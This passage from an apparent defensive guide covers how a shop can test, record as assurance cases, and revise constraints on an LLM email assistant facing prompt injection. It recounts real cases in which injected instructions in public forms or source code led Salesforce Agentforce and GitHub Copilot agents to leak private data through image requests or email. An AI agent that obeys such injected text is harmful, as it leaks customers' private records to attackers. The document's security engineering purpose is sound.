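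The shop can mostly avoid using a model to judge the trials. It can give each invented customer a unique name and address, and have code search for these details in all outgoing messages, web requests and image URLs. The code could miss details that an attacker got the assistant to translate or encode, so a person should also read a sample of the trials that the code marked as safe.

The third choice is how hard the attacker tries. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on a small open model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that increase may come from the choice of cases, since the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the fixed attacks ran on 420.

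Anthropic's September report has a cleaner comparison, between two versions of Gray Swan's attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. The newer version had trained longer and on more varied attacks.

| Model, with reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded, older attacker | Attempts that succeeded, newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

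Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older, weaker attacker but less safe against the newer, stronger one. A developer who compares two constraints using a weak attacker could likewise choose the worse constraint.

High figures can exaggerate the danger, too. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios used in the test and gave them 200 attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both limits apply less to an attacker who can build a close imitation of the shop's assistant.

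### What ordinary customers lose

The fourth test set measures how many correct answers the rule prevents. The shop runs 1,000 ordinary emails with and without the rule. The assistant answers 12 of them correctly only without it, mostly emails from customers who wrote from an address that doesn't match their order. At 5,000 emails a day, that comes to 60 emails a day.

This number is also subject to chance, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.1%, or about 35 to 105 emails a day. The sample also has to cover the kinds of traffic the shop will get. Few emails from July would be from people asking about a gift someone else ordered, but there may be many in December.

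Staff answer the blocked emails. At ten minutes each, 60 emails a day take ten hours, which costs $300 if staff time is $30 an hour. Customers also wait longer, and some may cancel their orders if staff take four hours to reply when the assistant would take a minute. People can no longer ask the assistant about an order that a partner placed. Engineers also spend time building and maintaining the rule.

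Some constraints let an email through but make the answer worse, so the shop should grade the answers as well as count blocked emails. Narisetty and colleagues recommend also measuring how often a defence requires a person's approval and how much it slows the system down.

Two defences can stop the same share of attacks but reduce an agent's usefulness by very different amounts. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the trained classifier DeBERTa and the language-model judge PromptArmor each reduced attack success to 7.5%, but the agent kept 90% of its usefulness with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa.

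### Deploying, narrowing or rejecting the rule

The shop can now compare what the rule saves with what it costs. If attackers make N attempts a month, each success costs L, and the rule reduces the success rate from p₀ to p₁ at a monthly cost of C, then the rule pays for itself when

N × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

With ten attempts a month, a drop in the attack success rate from 30% to 1.5%, and staff costs of $9,000 a month, the break-even value of L is 9,000 / (10 × 0.285), or about $3,200. The calculation uses the upper bound of 1.5% instead of the measured zero so that the shop doesn't overvalue the rule. N is the least reliable figure because the shop can count only the attacks it has noticed, so it should repeat the calculation with a much lower and a much higher N.

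When one successful attack would do damage that the shop couldn't recover from, the shop should set a maximum for the chance of any success instead of relying on the average loss. To keep that chance below about 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be no more than 0.05%, which would take about 6,000 independent trials without a success to establish. Few developers can write 6,000 different attacks, so for harm this serious it is better to remove the function or the data altogether. The shop can check the removal directly in the code.

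The shop should deploy the rule if all the code checks pass, the informed testers find no practical way around it, and it saves more than it costs (or, for irreparable harm, keeps the risk below the maximum). The shop should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

The shop should narrow the rule if it stops the attacks but most of the legitimate emails it blocks come from customers whom code can identify. If nine of the 12 blocked emails came from customers using a second address, the shop could send a confirmation link to the address on the order. That would leave three blocked emails in 1,000, or 15 a day. The link adds a new way to reach an order, so the shop has to run all four test sets again.

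The developer should reject the rule if the code can't reliably enforce it, if attackers who know about it succeed about as often with it as without it, or if another restriction gives the same protection with less loss of function. Until a replacement passes these tests, order lookups should stay off and staff should answer the emails that need them.

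## Recording the constraint as a claim that evidence can overturn

Suppose the lookup rule passes its tests and the shop deploys it. Two years later, the engineers who built it have left, and a new engineer notices that the rule sends 60 emails a day to staff. To decide whether to keep it, the new engineer needs to know what it was meant to prevent, what showed that it worked, and what would make it useless or unnecessary. The shop can record this information in an assurance case.

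Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices use assurance cases to convince regulators that a system is safe. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The shop needs about a page for each constraint.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Most diagrams of these arguments use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is officially defined in the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The table lists GSN's main elements and their letter codes, with examples from the shop's rule that deletes Unicode tag characters, which are invisible and can carry instructions to a model.

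| Element | Code | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | G | A claim | No text with tag characters reaches the model |
| Strategy | S | How the argument breaks up a goal | Consider each route by which text reaches the model |
| Solution | Sn | Evidence | Test results for emails, attachments and tracking pages |
| Context | C | Information that fixes what a claim means | Tag characters are the 128 positions from U+E0000 to U+E007F |
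| Assumption | A | Something the argument takes as true | The live system runs the same cleaning code as the test copy |
| Justification | J | The reason for a choice | Customers rarely use these characters, so deleting them costs little |
| Counter goal, or counterclaim | CG or CC | A claim that challenges another part of the argument | Old delivery notes reach the model without cleaning |

In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The shop doesn't need drawing software, because *Syntax in YAML* describes a plain-text version of GSN that a developer can store beside the code.

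Strategies can easily hide mistakes. In the example, the shop may test all three routes perfectly, but the goal is still false if old delivery notes also reach the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore ask for a separate claim, with its own support, that the list of cases is complete. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims have to prove the larger one. If they only strongly suggest it, either the reasoning is wrong or a claim is missing.

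### Three ways to defeat a claim

A defeater can attack a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives each kind a name:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an engineer finds a tag character in the log of requests to the API.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The test script might have removed the tag characters itself, which would have left the cleaning code with nothing to do.
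- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but shows that the claim doesn't follow from it. The tests may have been sound but covered only emails and attachments, while the assistant also reads tracking pages.

Each kind needs a different response. If a tag character appears in the log, the shop has to fix its code. If the test script was faulty, the code may be fine, but the shop has to repeat the tests. If the tests left out a route, the shop can keep its existing results and test that route as well.

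Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence in a claim as the absence of doubt, so confidence increases as people eliminate reasons for doubt. On this view, a claim that nobody has tried to defeat deserves little confidence, even if it has plenty of favourable evidence.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle doubts about an argument. Anyone can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of the argument. The affected claim and every claim that depends on it then count as unsupported, and someone investigates. If the doubt is justified, the developer changes the system or the argument, or accepts the problem as a residual risk if it is minor enough. If the doubt is mistaken, it stays in the record with an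 explanation of why, so that anyone with the same doubt can find it.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Suppose the shop argues that nobody can use invisible text to make the assistant delete the shop's inbox, because no invisible text reaches the model. A tester then gets some through. The argument has failed, but its conclusion is still true if the assistant has no tool for deleting mail. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore mark a claim as unsupported when a smaller claim it rests on turns out to be false, and call it false only when something contradicts it directly.

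*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It also recommends addressing the most significant defeaters first, since new threats will appear after deployment. Nobody should use a claim to justify giving the shop's assistant more access while a doubt about that claim is unresolved, but the shop doesn't have to switch the assistant off over every doubt.

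People who built a constraint tend to notice evidence that it works. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), suggests countering this bias by building a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. At the shop, someone who didn't write the lookup rule could try to argue, with evidence, that an email can still extract another customer's order.

### Why "the attack is blocked" is a poor claim

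Bloomfield and Rushby separate two steps that people often combine. The first step uses evidence to support a claim about something measured, for example that the shop's tests delivered no tag characters to the API. The second step, which needs its own justification, connects that measurement to a useful claim, for example that attackers can't give the assistant invisible instructions.

The claim "No text with these characters reaches the model" is close to what the shop can measure. There are 128 tag characters and three known routes, so 384 short tests cover every character on every route. The shop can add tests for stray surrogates and nested encodings. One tag character in the request log would be enough to disprove the claim.

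"The attack is blocked" is much harder to test. If an attacker writes the same instruction with variation selectors, or in plain English, people can disagree about whether it is the same attack. The claim may also seem true when the constraint did nothing, because the model happened to ignore the instruction during the test. The provider can also change the model's behaviour without telling the shop, which could make a true claim false.

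When attackers find a new encoding, the narrow claim is still true, but it no longer supports the useful claim. The shop can see that it should keep the cleaning code and add a rule for the new encoding. If the shop had recorded only the broad claim, it would learn only that its constraint had failed, and someone might remove code that still works.

A narrow claim can be true and of little use, however. The record therefore also has to state the useful claim and explain the connection. To judge whether evidence supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

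log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. It is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way.

The shop can apply the same reasoning to its tests of the lookup rule, in which none of 200 attack emails succeeded. If the trials were independent, the probability of that result is 82% at a true success rate of 0.1%, 37% at 0.5%, and 4.9% at 1.5%. The result is therefore about 17 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1.5%, but only 2.2 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.5%. The tests are good evidence against a rate of 1.5% but can hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%.

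Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that testing alone can establish very low failure rates. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. If they already had good reason to be 95% confident that the software contained no critical faults, the same test would support a prediction of about 10n further hours without failure. That confidence has to come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

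An engineer can fully understand 20 lines of code that delete a range of characters. Nobody understands a large language model that well, least of all a developer who can reach it only through an API. Claims about what reaches the model, or what the database will return to it, can therefore meet a stricter standard than claims about the model's behaviour.

### The 2024 argument and its ambiguous defeater

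Momcilovic and colleagues used GSN when they proposed limiting the attack surface of a model that the developer can't retrain. The proposal is part of an example argument about natural-language tasks, such as translating or generating text. Their description gives these roles to its main parts:

| Label | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| G2 | The system is robust across natural-language tasks |
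| CG2A | Attackers may use certain character sets to extract system instructions |
| S2, S2.1 | Focus on common attack patterns, and filter risky characters and sequences |
| G2.1 | The system mitigates manual attacks, such as jailbreaks |
| G2.1.1 | Attack patterns can be observed |
| G2.1.1.1 | Added constraints limit the attack surface |
| G2.2 | The system mitigates automatic attacks, such as optimised strings |
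| G2.2.1, G2.2.2 | Perplexity filters detect suspicious inputs, and paraphrasing filters reword them |
| S2.2.1A, J2.2.1 | Install a first safeguard, based on a naive best estimate |
| CG2.2.1 | The safeguard has errors and vulnerabilities of its own |
| S2.2.1B | Handle those errors using new information |
| CG2B | Some attacks, such as approximate model inversion, will probably remain possible |

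The argument normally develops as it does under G2.2, where a developer installs a crude safeguard, records its weaknesses as a counterclaim, and uses new information to improve it. G2.1.1 and G2.1.1.1 cover the case where using that information would require the provider to retrain the model. For the shop, G2.1.1 might be the claim that staff can recognise emails meant to extract orders, and G2.1.1.1 the claim that the lookup rule limits what the sender can obtain through them.

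The constraints stay "until an appropriate defeater and updated strategy can be formulated". Here, "defeater" could mean a finding that overturns the claim about the constraint, or something that defeats the attack, such as a retrained model or a better safeguard.

The sentence on its own slightly favours reading "defeater" as an answer to the attack. Developers don't usually have to wait for someone to "formulate" bad news about their work, and "appropriate" suggests something they want. The word "defeater" would also fit this reading, because Momcilovic and colleagues record attacks as counterclaims, and one way to refute a defeater in Assurance 2.0 is to aim a second defeater at it.

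The rest of the paper supports reading "defeater" as a finding against the constraint. Its introduction mentions strategies and "their technical or legal defeaters", so the defeaters count against the developer's own plans. Its other example, about translating computer code, describes generating defeaters to goals that used to be valid and retiring safeguards that are no longer needed. This is also the standard meaning of the word, so it is the better interpretation. It includes welcome findings as well as unwelcome ones, because the claim that an application needs a constraint can fail when the constraint becomes redundant.

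The shop should record evidence that someone got around the lookup rule separately from evidence that the rule is no longer necessary, because the shop needs a better rule in the first case and can consider lifting the rule in the second.

Momcilovic and colleagues present the two arguments as examples. They didn't test whether developers who argue this way build safer applications, and they left evaluation for later work. The lead author has since published *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable vocabulary for the GSN notation, last updated in January 2026.

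### A record for the email assistant

The shop can fit the argument for its lookup rule into a short table. The dates and version number here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop emails from making the assistant give one customer's details to somebody else |
| Claim | While the assistant handles an email, the order database returns only the orders of the customer whose address the mail server verified |
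| Why the claim serves the purpose | The assistant can't reveal order details that it never receives, whatever the email says |
| Evidence | On 1 December 2026, the database refused every forbidden call in the code checks. It also refused all 58 forbidden requests that the model made during 200 attack emails, and no other customer's details left the system. A second engineer read the database account's permissions |
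| Context | Assistant version 3.2, with no memory between emails; exact model version and settings stored with the test results |
| Assumptions | The mail server rejects forged addresses, and customers control their own email accounts |
| Defeater: leftover token | A token from an earlier email still opens that customer's orders |
| Defeater: different permissions | The live database account has wider permissions than the one in the tests |
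| Defeater: shared records | A customer's own order contains somebody else's details |
| Known cost | About 12 in 1,000 ordinary emails go to staff |
| Owner | The lead engineer for the order system |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, database or mail server changes |

A leftover token would rebut the claim, because the database would return the wrong customer's orders. Different permissions would undermine the evidence, because the tests would have checked an account that the application never uses for customers' emails. Shared records would undercut the argument, because a gift order would show the buyer the recipient's address even if the database returned exactly the right orders.

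The shop already knows that this happens, so it can't dismiss the defeater about shared records. It has to change the system or accept the risk. It could leave recipients' addresses and staff notes out of the lookup, and keep the defeater in the record to explain why they are missing.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a template for such entries. They reviewed 46 papers and identified 16 things worth recording about a defeater, grouped under what, why, who, when, where and how. In one example, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its designers assumed the sensors would compensate for each other's errors, but poor calibration could make the errors worse. The card records this assumption, the conditions that trigger the problem, a proposed fix, the fact that some drones can't use the fix, and the remaining risk of failing to detect an aircraft.

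A card for the shop's gift orders would note that the problem is most common in December. It would list the new lookup as the fix and describe a script that searches outgoing replies for addresses that don't belong to the sender. It would also list the residual risk that customers might still type someone else's details into a delivery note.

Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list trivial problems and omit serious ones to make a system look safe. A template can't prevent this, but the shop can make it harder by having someone other than the rule's owner add defeaters, and by keeping rejected defeaters along with the reasons for rejecting them. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how well other people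 use them.

### Using language models to look for defeaters

Language models can suggest problems that the people who built a system have overlooked. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two assurance cases and asked for every defeater it could find, without examples or background. The case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 61 claims and 103 defeaters written by analysts. The other case, for a drone's battery, had six claims and 20 defeaters.

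In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Some of the defeaters it missed required specialist knowledge, but others were doubts about an assumption in the claim. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts, but not GPT-3.5, asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, because a similar one could give a false reading.

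When the researchers asked for more ideas about the drone, the model produced five reasonable defeaters that the analysts had overlooked. One was interference from birds, which do attack drones. The model also produced repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints. The study doesn't show how many poor suggestions a person would have to read to find a good one.

People also find it difficult to agree on which suggestions are good. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 170 defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers scored how well each defeater identified a flaw, the part of the argument it affected, and the reason it mattered. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

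κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of defeaters that received the same score from both reviewers, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The reviewers gave the same score to the reasons for 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six values was 0.44.

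One reviewer gave the top score to the reasons for 55 of those 75 defeaters and the other did so for 50, but they often disagreed about which ones deserved it. Their low agreement therefore doesn't mean that the defeaters were bad.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to score the defeaters, and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because they tested mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored differently, and compared the classifiers' answers with both reviewers' scores. Against either reviewer alone, the same classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. It also gave the top score to nearly everything, including the flaw descriptions in 47 of 50 collider defeaters.

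Language models have similar limits when they review whole assurance cases. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real problems but also invented facts and made comments too general to help. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to check the reviews. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise describes language-model methods for finding defeaters as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

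These studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the shop should expect better suggestions. It can also test many of them directly, an advantage over the collider's reviewers. If a model suggests that an old token might still work, an engineer can try one in minutes. Given what GPT-3.5 missed, the shop should also ask the model to list every assumption behind each claim and look for defeaters to each one.

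### Who relies on the record

The record is most useful to people who didn't help build the rule. Gohar and colleagues recommend trying their cards first on systems that one team develops and another maintains. Staff responding to a leak can use the record to see which claim has failed and who owns it. An auditor, or a business customer deciding whether to trust the application, can check the argument without reconstructing it. The provider can see which model version the tests covered and which behaviour the developer is still working around.

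A list of unresolved defeaters would help an attacker, so the shop should restrict access to it and give outsiders a summary.

### What EU law requires

Regulators may also want to see the record. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry often does. It applies the term to the company that trains a general-purpose AI model and also to a firm that builds an application and puts it into service under its own name. The recruitment firm is therefore the provider of an AI system under the Act, even though it can't retrain the model.

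The Act's strictest duties for applications cover high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The shop's email assistant is probably not high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their security measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't require the fix to be in the model, so a tested constraint can help the recruitment firm comply.

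The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Because this duty covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed dates.

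A manipulated CV could lead to a serious incident if it caused unlawful discrimination, but not if a recruiter noticed the false mark and ignored it. Momcilovic and colleagues point out that if a safeguard repeatedly stops the same potentially serious problem, a regulator might treat the repetition as a sign of poor risk management. A record showing that the firm investigated each time would help it answer that charge.

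Article 53 of the Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the firms that build on them, and to keep the documents up to date. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Article 53 doesn't set a deadline for repairing a jailbreak, or explicitly require the provider to warn every customer about one. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will require the recruitment firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the firm needs. The firm could use that agreement to ask for notice of known attacks and model changes.

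The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products sold in the EU. A shop that runs its own assistant isn't selling the assistant, so the Act probably doesn't apply to the shop, but it could apply to a company that sells assistant software to shops. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A constraint could count as a mitigating measure, in which case the 14 days would run from the date it became available.

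From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will also require manufacturers to take care that components from other companies don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and address it in its own product.

It is unclear whether a language model counts as a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and software as computer code. Model weights are numbers, but they are useless without code to run them. If a company ships open weights inside its product, there is a strong case for treating the model as a component.

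The case is weaker for a model behind an API, which stays on the provider's servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its development. The assistant can't work without the model, but the company selling the assistant didn't design the model or control its training. That company could argue that the model is an outside service, and a regulator could answer that it is an essential part of what customers bought.

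This uncertainty affects the duty to report the flaw to the model's provider more than the duty to report an exploited vulnerability to the authorities. If attackers use injected instructions to extract data through the assistant, the assistant has an exploitable weakness, whether or not the model is legally a component. The company should therefore prepare to meet the 24-hour deadline. Its record should show when it learned of the attack, what evidence it had, and when the constraint was ready.

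## Replacing or lifting the constraint when it is defeated

The shop has recorded 1 March 2027 as the review date for the lookup rule, but the rule could fail or become unnecessary before then. The shop needs a way to notice if that happens and a first response that staff can carry out without a meeting.

| Event | Signal to monitor | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone bypasses the constraint | A forbidden action in the logs, private data in an outgoing message, or a researcher's report | Switch to a cruder limit that closes the whole path, and save the logs |
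| An assumption stops being true | A change to tools, permissions, connected services or the ownership of a trusted address | Undo the change, or close the path until the tests pass again |
| The model changes | An untested version identifier in the API's responses, or a retirement notice | Stay on the tested version if possible, and try the new one on a copy |
| The provider repairs the flaw | A release note, a reply to the shop's report, or a recorded attack that stops working | Leave the constraint on and start the tests for lifting it |
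| The cost becomes too high | More emails going to staff, longer waits, complaints, or staff working around the limit | Look for a narrower rule before removing this one |

Bypasses are the hardest of these to detect because a reply that leaks data can look like any other. The shop can add invented customers to its live database and have code raise an alarm if their details appear in outgoing mail. With 20 invented customers among 50,000 records, a thief who copied 10,000 records at random would take at least one invented record about 99% of the time. For a thief who copied 1,000, the chance falls to about a third, and a thief who took only one customer's address would almost certainly go unnoticed.

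A constraint that has blocked nothing for a month may have faced no attacks or may have stopped running. To tell the difference, the shop can schedule a program that attempts a forbidden lookup every day and alerts staff if the lookup succeeds.

The first repair after a bypass is often too narrow. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how the agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, saved its edits to disk before the user chose to keep or undo them, so an injected change to a settings file could take effect immediately. In the August 2025 release, the agent asked for confirmation before changing certain sensitive files (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) reported in November that an agent following injected instructions could still get past this check. Microsoft fixed this by guarding newly created files in the same way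 as modified ones.

When someone bypasses a rule, the developer should list every other operation with the same effect as the one the rule restricted. If a shop's limit on refunds fails, for example, the shop should also check whether the assistant can issue store credit or send a free replacement.

### Salesforce's expired domain

Companies that manage customer records in Salesforce can use its Agentforce product to build agents that read those records. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, describes how the security firm Noma found a way to steal the records. An outsider could put instructions in a public enquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could follow the instructions and place customer data in the address of an image.

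Salesforce already restricted its pages to loading images from a list of trusted domains, so a request to an attacker's server should have failed. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma's researchers bought it and received the data.

Salesforce's assumption that every domain on the list still belonged to someone it trusted failed when one domain expired. In the terms of an assurance case, the expired domain undercut the argument that data couldn't reach an attacker. The code that enforced the list worked as written and would have passed every test with an unlisted address, so testing it more often would not have revealed the problem. A weekly script that looked up each domain's owner and expiry date could have detected the expired domain.

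Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that Salesforce first corrected the old list and then added a stricter mechanism. It began enforcing the stricter list on 8 September, 42 days after the report. This order is sensible because correcting an entry closes the known hole quickly, while a new mechanism takes time to build and can disrupt customers.

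TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that an administrator now has to approve any external address that an agent generates or calls, apart from Salesforce's own standard ones. Agents that linked to another company's documentation or feedback forms could stop working properly until an administrator approved those sites.

The stricter list still relies on the assumption that failed, since an approved domain can expire. An entry also applies throughout a customer's Salesforce system, so an administrator who adds a site for another purpose may also let the agent reach it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* advises against broad entries that cover sites where anyone can post content, and recommends forbidding images from a listed site unless the application needs them.

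Some products can trust specific links instead of a whole domain. The workplace search company Glean lets administrators trust only the exact link that a tool returned. If the model adds anything to the address, such as a customer's name, the software treats the link as untrusted. This protection depends much less on who owns the domain, because even an attacker who buys it can't receive data that the model adds to a link.

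In April 2026, the security firm Capsule disclosed another way to steal customer records through Agentforce. The instructions again arrived through a public form, but the agent sent the data by email, which the list of trusted addresses didn't control. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. The list still worked as Salesforce had designed it, so a developer in this position should keep the first limit and add one on the second channel.

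### GitHub's images

The name Copilot Chat covers several GitHub products, and researchers found similar flaws in two of them. The 2024 flaw was in an extension for VS Code, which runs on a programmer's own machine, while the 2025 flaw was in the chat on GitHub's website. Researchers in 2025 exploited the same outward channel, but they didn't bypass the 2024 repair because it was in a different product.

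Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a flaw in the extension, which followed instructions hidden in source code and displayed images from any address. An attacker could use the request for an image to obtain parts of the conversation. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June.

Accounts of that fix differ. Embrace The Red concluded that the extension no longer displayed images, while Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that GitHub had blocked only images from untrusted domains. A later advisory, Microsoft's *VS Code*, fits Willison's account better, because it says that VS Code had been checking a list of trusted domains before displaying a remote image in a chat.

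VS Code used one list of trusted addresses to decide both whether to warn a person before opening a link in a browser and whether the agent could fetch a page without asking. In May 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw that made some untrusted addresses match the list, and reviewed everything that depended on the list. Because a site that is safe for a person to visit may not be safe for a model to send data to, Microsoft stopped using the list for chat, made the agent ask before fetching from a new address, and removed remote images from chat.

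On the website, a separate restriction let browsers load images in Copilot Chat only from domains that GitHub owned. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a way around it through GitHub's own image service, which fetches pictures from other sites and passes them on. The service accepted only addresses that GitHub had already signed, so an attacker couldn't have the model write stolen text into a new address. But the model could still choose which approved images to request, and a series of those choices could leak private data. GitHub's assumption that a signed address couldn't do so held only for a single request.

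GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025. Legit Security, which had reported it, says that GitHub turned off image display in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* says more narrowly that GitHub told the researcher it had disallowed the use of the image service to leak data. Turning off images would achieve that, so the two accounts are compatible. Turning off images was also safer than blocking one pattern of image requests, because attackers could have looked for another pattern.

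Images don't appear to have returned to the chat's answers. GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) announced in July that all subscribers could attach images and PDFs to a chat on the website, but this doesn't let the model display images. It also gives attackers another way to reach the model, since a picture can contain written instructions. If the shop added a similar feature, it would need to update its map of paths even though the outward channel was still closed.

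### When the model changes

A new model version can make a constraint unnecessary or more important. Newer models usually resist injections better, but Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent Claude models on single harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5's training hardly helped against TAP's calendar injections.

Measured robustness can fall even when the model stays the same, as it did for Opus 5 when Gray Swan used its newer attacker. The shop should therefore record the date and type of the attacks along with the model version, and update its attacks before it tests a new model.

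Some applications change models without a new release. In September 2025, GitHub announced automatic selection, in which Copilot Chat picks a model based partly on availability. In GitHub's earlier security tests, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to resist injections best among the models tried, but suitable wording could still make it fail reliably. An application that switches models needs constraints strong enough for the least resistant model it might use.

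A version change can also alter which constraint the shop needs. Models differ in which invisible characters they can read, so the shop should repeat its tests with several encodings to check whether deleting tag characters is still enough. If the new version refuses more harmless requests, the shop may also want to loosen a filter that was already stopping some genuine customers.

Pinning gives the shop time for these tests, but only until the provider retires the old version. The shop should look up the retirement date in the provider's current terms, check whether a different date applies if it buys the model through a cloud company, and plan backwards from there. If the provider gives 60 days' notice, and testing takes two weeks, repairs two, and a gradual rollout four, the shop has only four days to spare. It should begin testing as soon as a replacement is available instead of waiting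 for the notice.

If the replacement fails the tests and the old version is about to become unavailable, the shop has to move to another model or switch off the affected function. Running the replacement behind a filter that blocks every known attack would still leave the shop exposed to attacks that are worded differently.

A gradual rollout also helps with ordinary faults. On 8 April 2025, an updated version of GPT-4o intermittently stopped users from uploading images to Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. GitHub paused the rollout after more than 17 hours, and the problem ended 16 minutes later (GitHub, 2025). The shop should agree in advance which signals will stop a rollout, so that it doesn't spend most of a day deciding.

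### Lifting a constraint after the provider's fix

Suppose the shop refunds up to $50 automatically and has staff approve larger refunds up to $500. The provider announces a new version of the model that resists injected instructions, and the shop wants to know whether it still needs the approvals.

A recorded attack that stops working is weak evidence of a repair. Researchers who had shown a data leak in an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio found that their injections failed after Microsoft's fix. They reported in a post for the Cloud Security Alliance that the fix seemed to consist mainly of classifiers that recognised the known text. A new wording might still have reached the model. The provider's announcement may also cover only its own app, as OpenAI's did with Atlas, so the shop has to test the API it uses.

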